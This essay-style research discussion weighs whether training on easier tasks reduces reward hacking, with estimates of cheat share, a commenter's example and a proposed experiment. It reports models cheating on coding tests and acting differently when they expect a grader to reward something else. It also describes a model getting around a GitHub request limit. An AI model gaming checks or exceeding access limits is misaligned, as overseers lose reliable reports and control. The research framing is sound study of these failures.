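One argument from August 2026 is that developers should "RL less", or apply less reinforcement learning. According to this argument, recent cheating comes from training on tasks at the edge of a model's competence, which the model usually fails on one attempt but passes at least once in 64. These tasks are thought to teach the most, but they may also leave no room for behaviour that doesn't raise the score, including any inclination the model had to respect the task's purpose. The proposed remedy is to train on easier tasks, which a model passes about once in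 four attempts, and to give up the last few per cent of improvement.

This could work because training reinforces rewarded answers, and cheats can make up a larger share of those answers when the model rarely solves the task honestly. In the coding experiment by Wong and colleagues, the model cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09% of answers before training. If every such attempt earned full reward and the rate were the same on easy and hard tasks, a model that honestly solved 1.5% of the hard tasks would have cheats in about 5.7% of its rewarded answers there. If it honestly solved 25% of the easy tasks, the share there would be about 0.36%. The exploit's starting share would therefore be about sixteen times as large on the hard tasks.

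One commenter replied that people value the capability they would have to give up. The commenter had asked Claude Fable how a mechanic in a video game worked, and the web had no answer. The model found the game, got around a limit on requests to the code-hosting site GitHub, downloaded 84 MB of decompiled source code and worked out the answer. The example also supports the other side, because getting around a limit is close to what Gray Swan counts as crossing a boundary, and the same persistence could be harmful in another task.

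The loss might also be much larger than a few per cent. *Frontier Learning* (2026) trained models on puzzles, mathematics and graph problems, continually adjusting the tasks to keep them at the edge of the models' capability. This method kept improving after others had levelled off, and on one task it scored 71.8 against 33.3. The other methods used fixed, random or differently selected tasks rather than deliberately easy ones, so the gap doesn't directly measure how much capability would be lost by training on easier tasks. But it suggests that the choice of difficulty matters more as training gets longer.

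A different commenter described how developers might avoid the loss by using more computation. If an easy task added a tenth as much capability as a hard one but only a hundredth as much misalignment, training on ten times as many easy tasks would give the same capability with a tenth of the misalignment. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that each additional easy task adds as much capability as the last. If progress on easy tasks levels off, no amount of extra training on them will make up the difference.

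### An experiment that could settle the dispute

A developer could test this by training copies of one starting model on easy and hard versions of the same kind of task. As the models improve, the developer would replace the tasks to keep success rates near 25% on the easy set and 1.5% on the hard set. Both sets would contain the same loophole, and hidden tests would measure how many problems the models solved honestly. As controls, other copies would train on tasks without the loophole.

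Cheating is best compared between models of equal capability, because a model that has learned less may also have had less opportunity to discover an exploit. The easy-task runs would therefore need extra computation until they stopped improving. If they caught up with the hard-task runs and cheated less, developers could reduce cheating by training longer on easier tasks. If they levelled off at a lower score, the difference would be the capability lost by choosing easier tasks.

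Penalising detected cheating in half of the runs at each difficulty would show whether the penalty reduces capability more as tasks get harder. That matters for the leading models, because developers are likely to train them on tasks the models often fail. With four combinations of difficulty and penalty, and a variation of 1 point between runs, the earlier calculation implies that ruling out a 2-point loss would take about 24 runs, plus the controls. This is affordable for a small model but probably not for one the size of Astra.

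Researchers should also test the finished models in situations the penalty never covered, including teams in which another agent has already cheated. The contrastive-document test could then show whether the models stay honest when they expect the grader to reward something different. A penalised model that matched the controls' capability, rarely cheated in new situations and had a small grader gap would be much stronger evidence than a low cheating rate and a high ranking.
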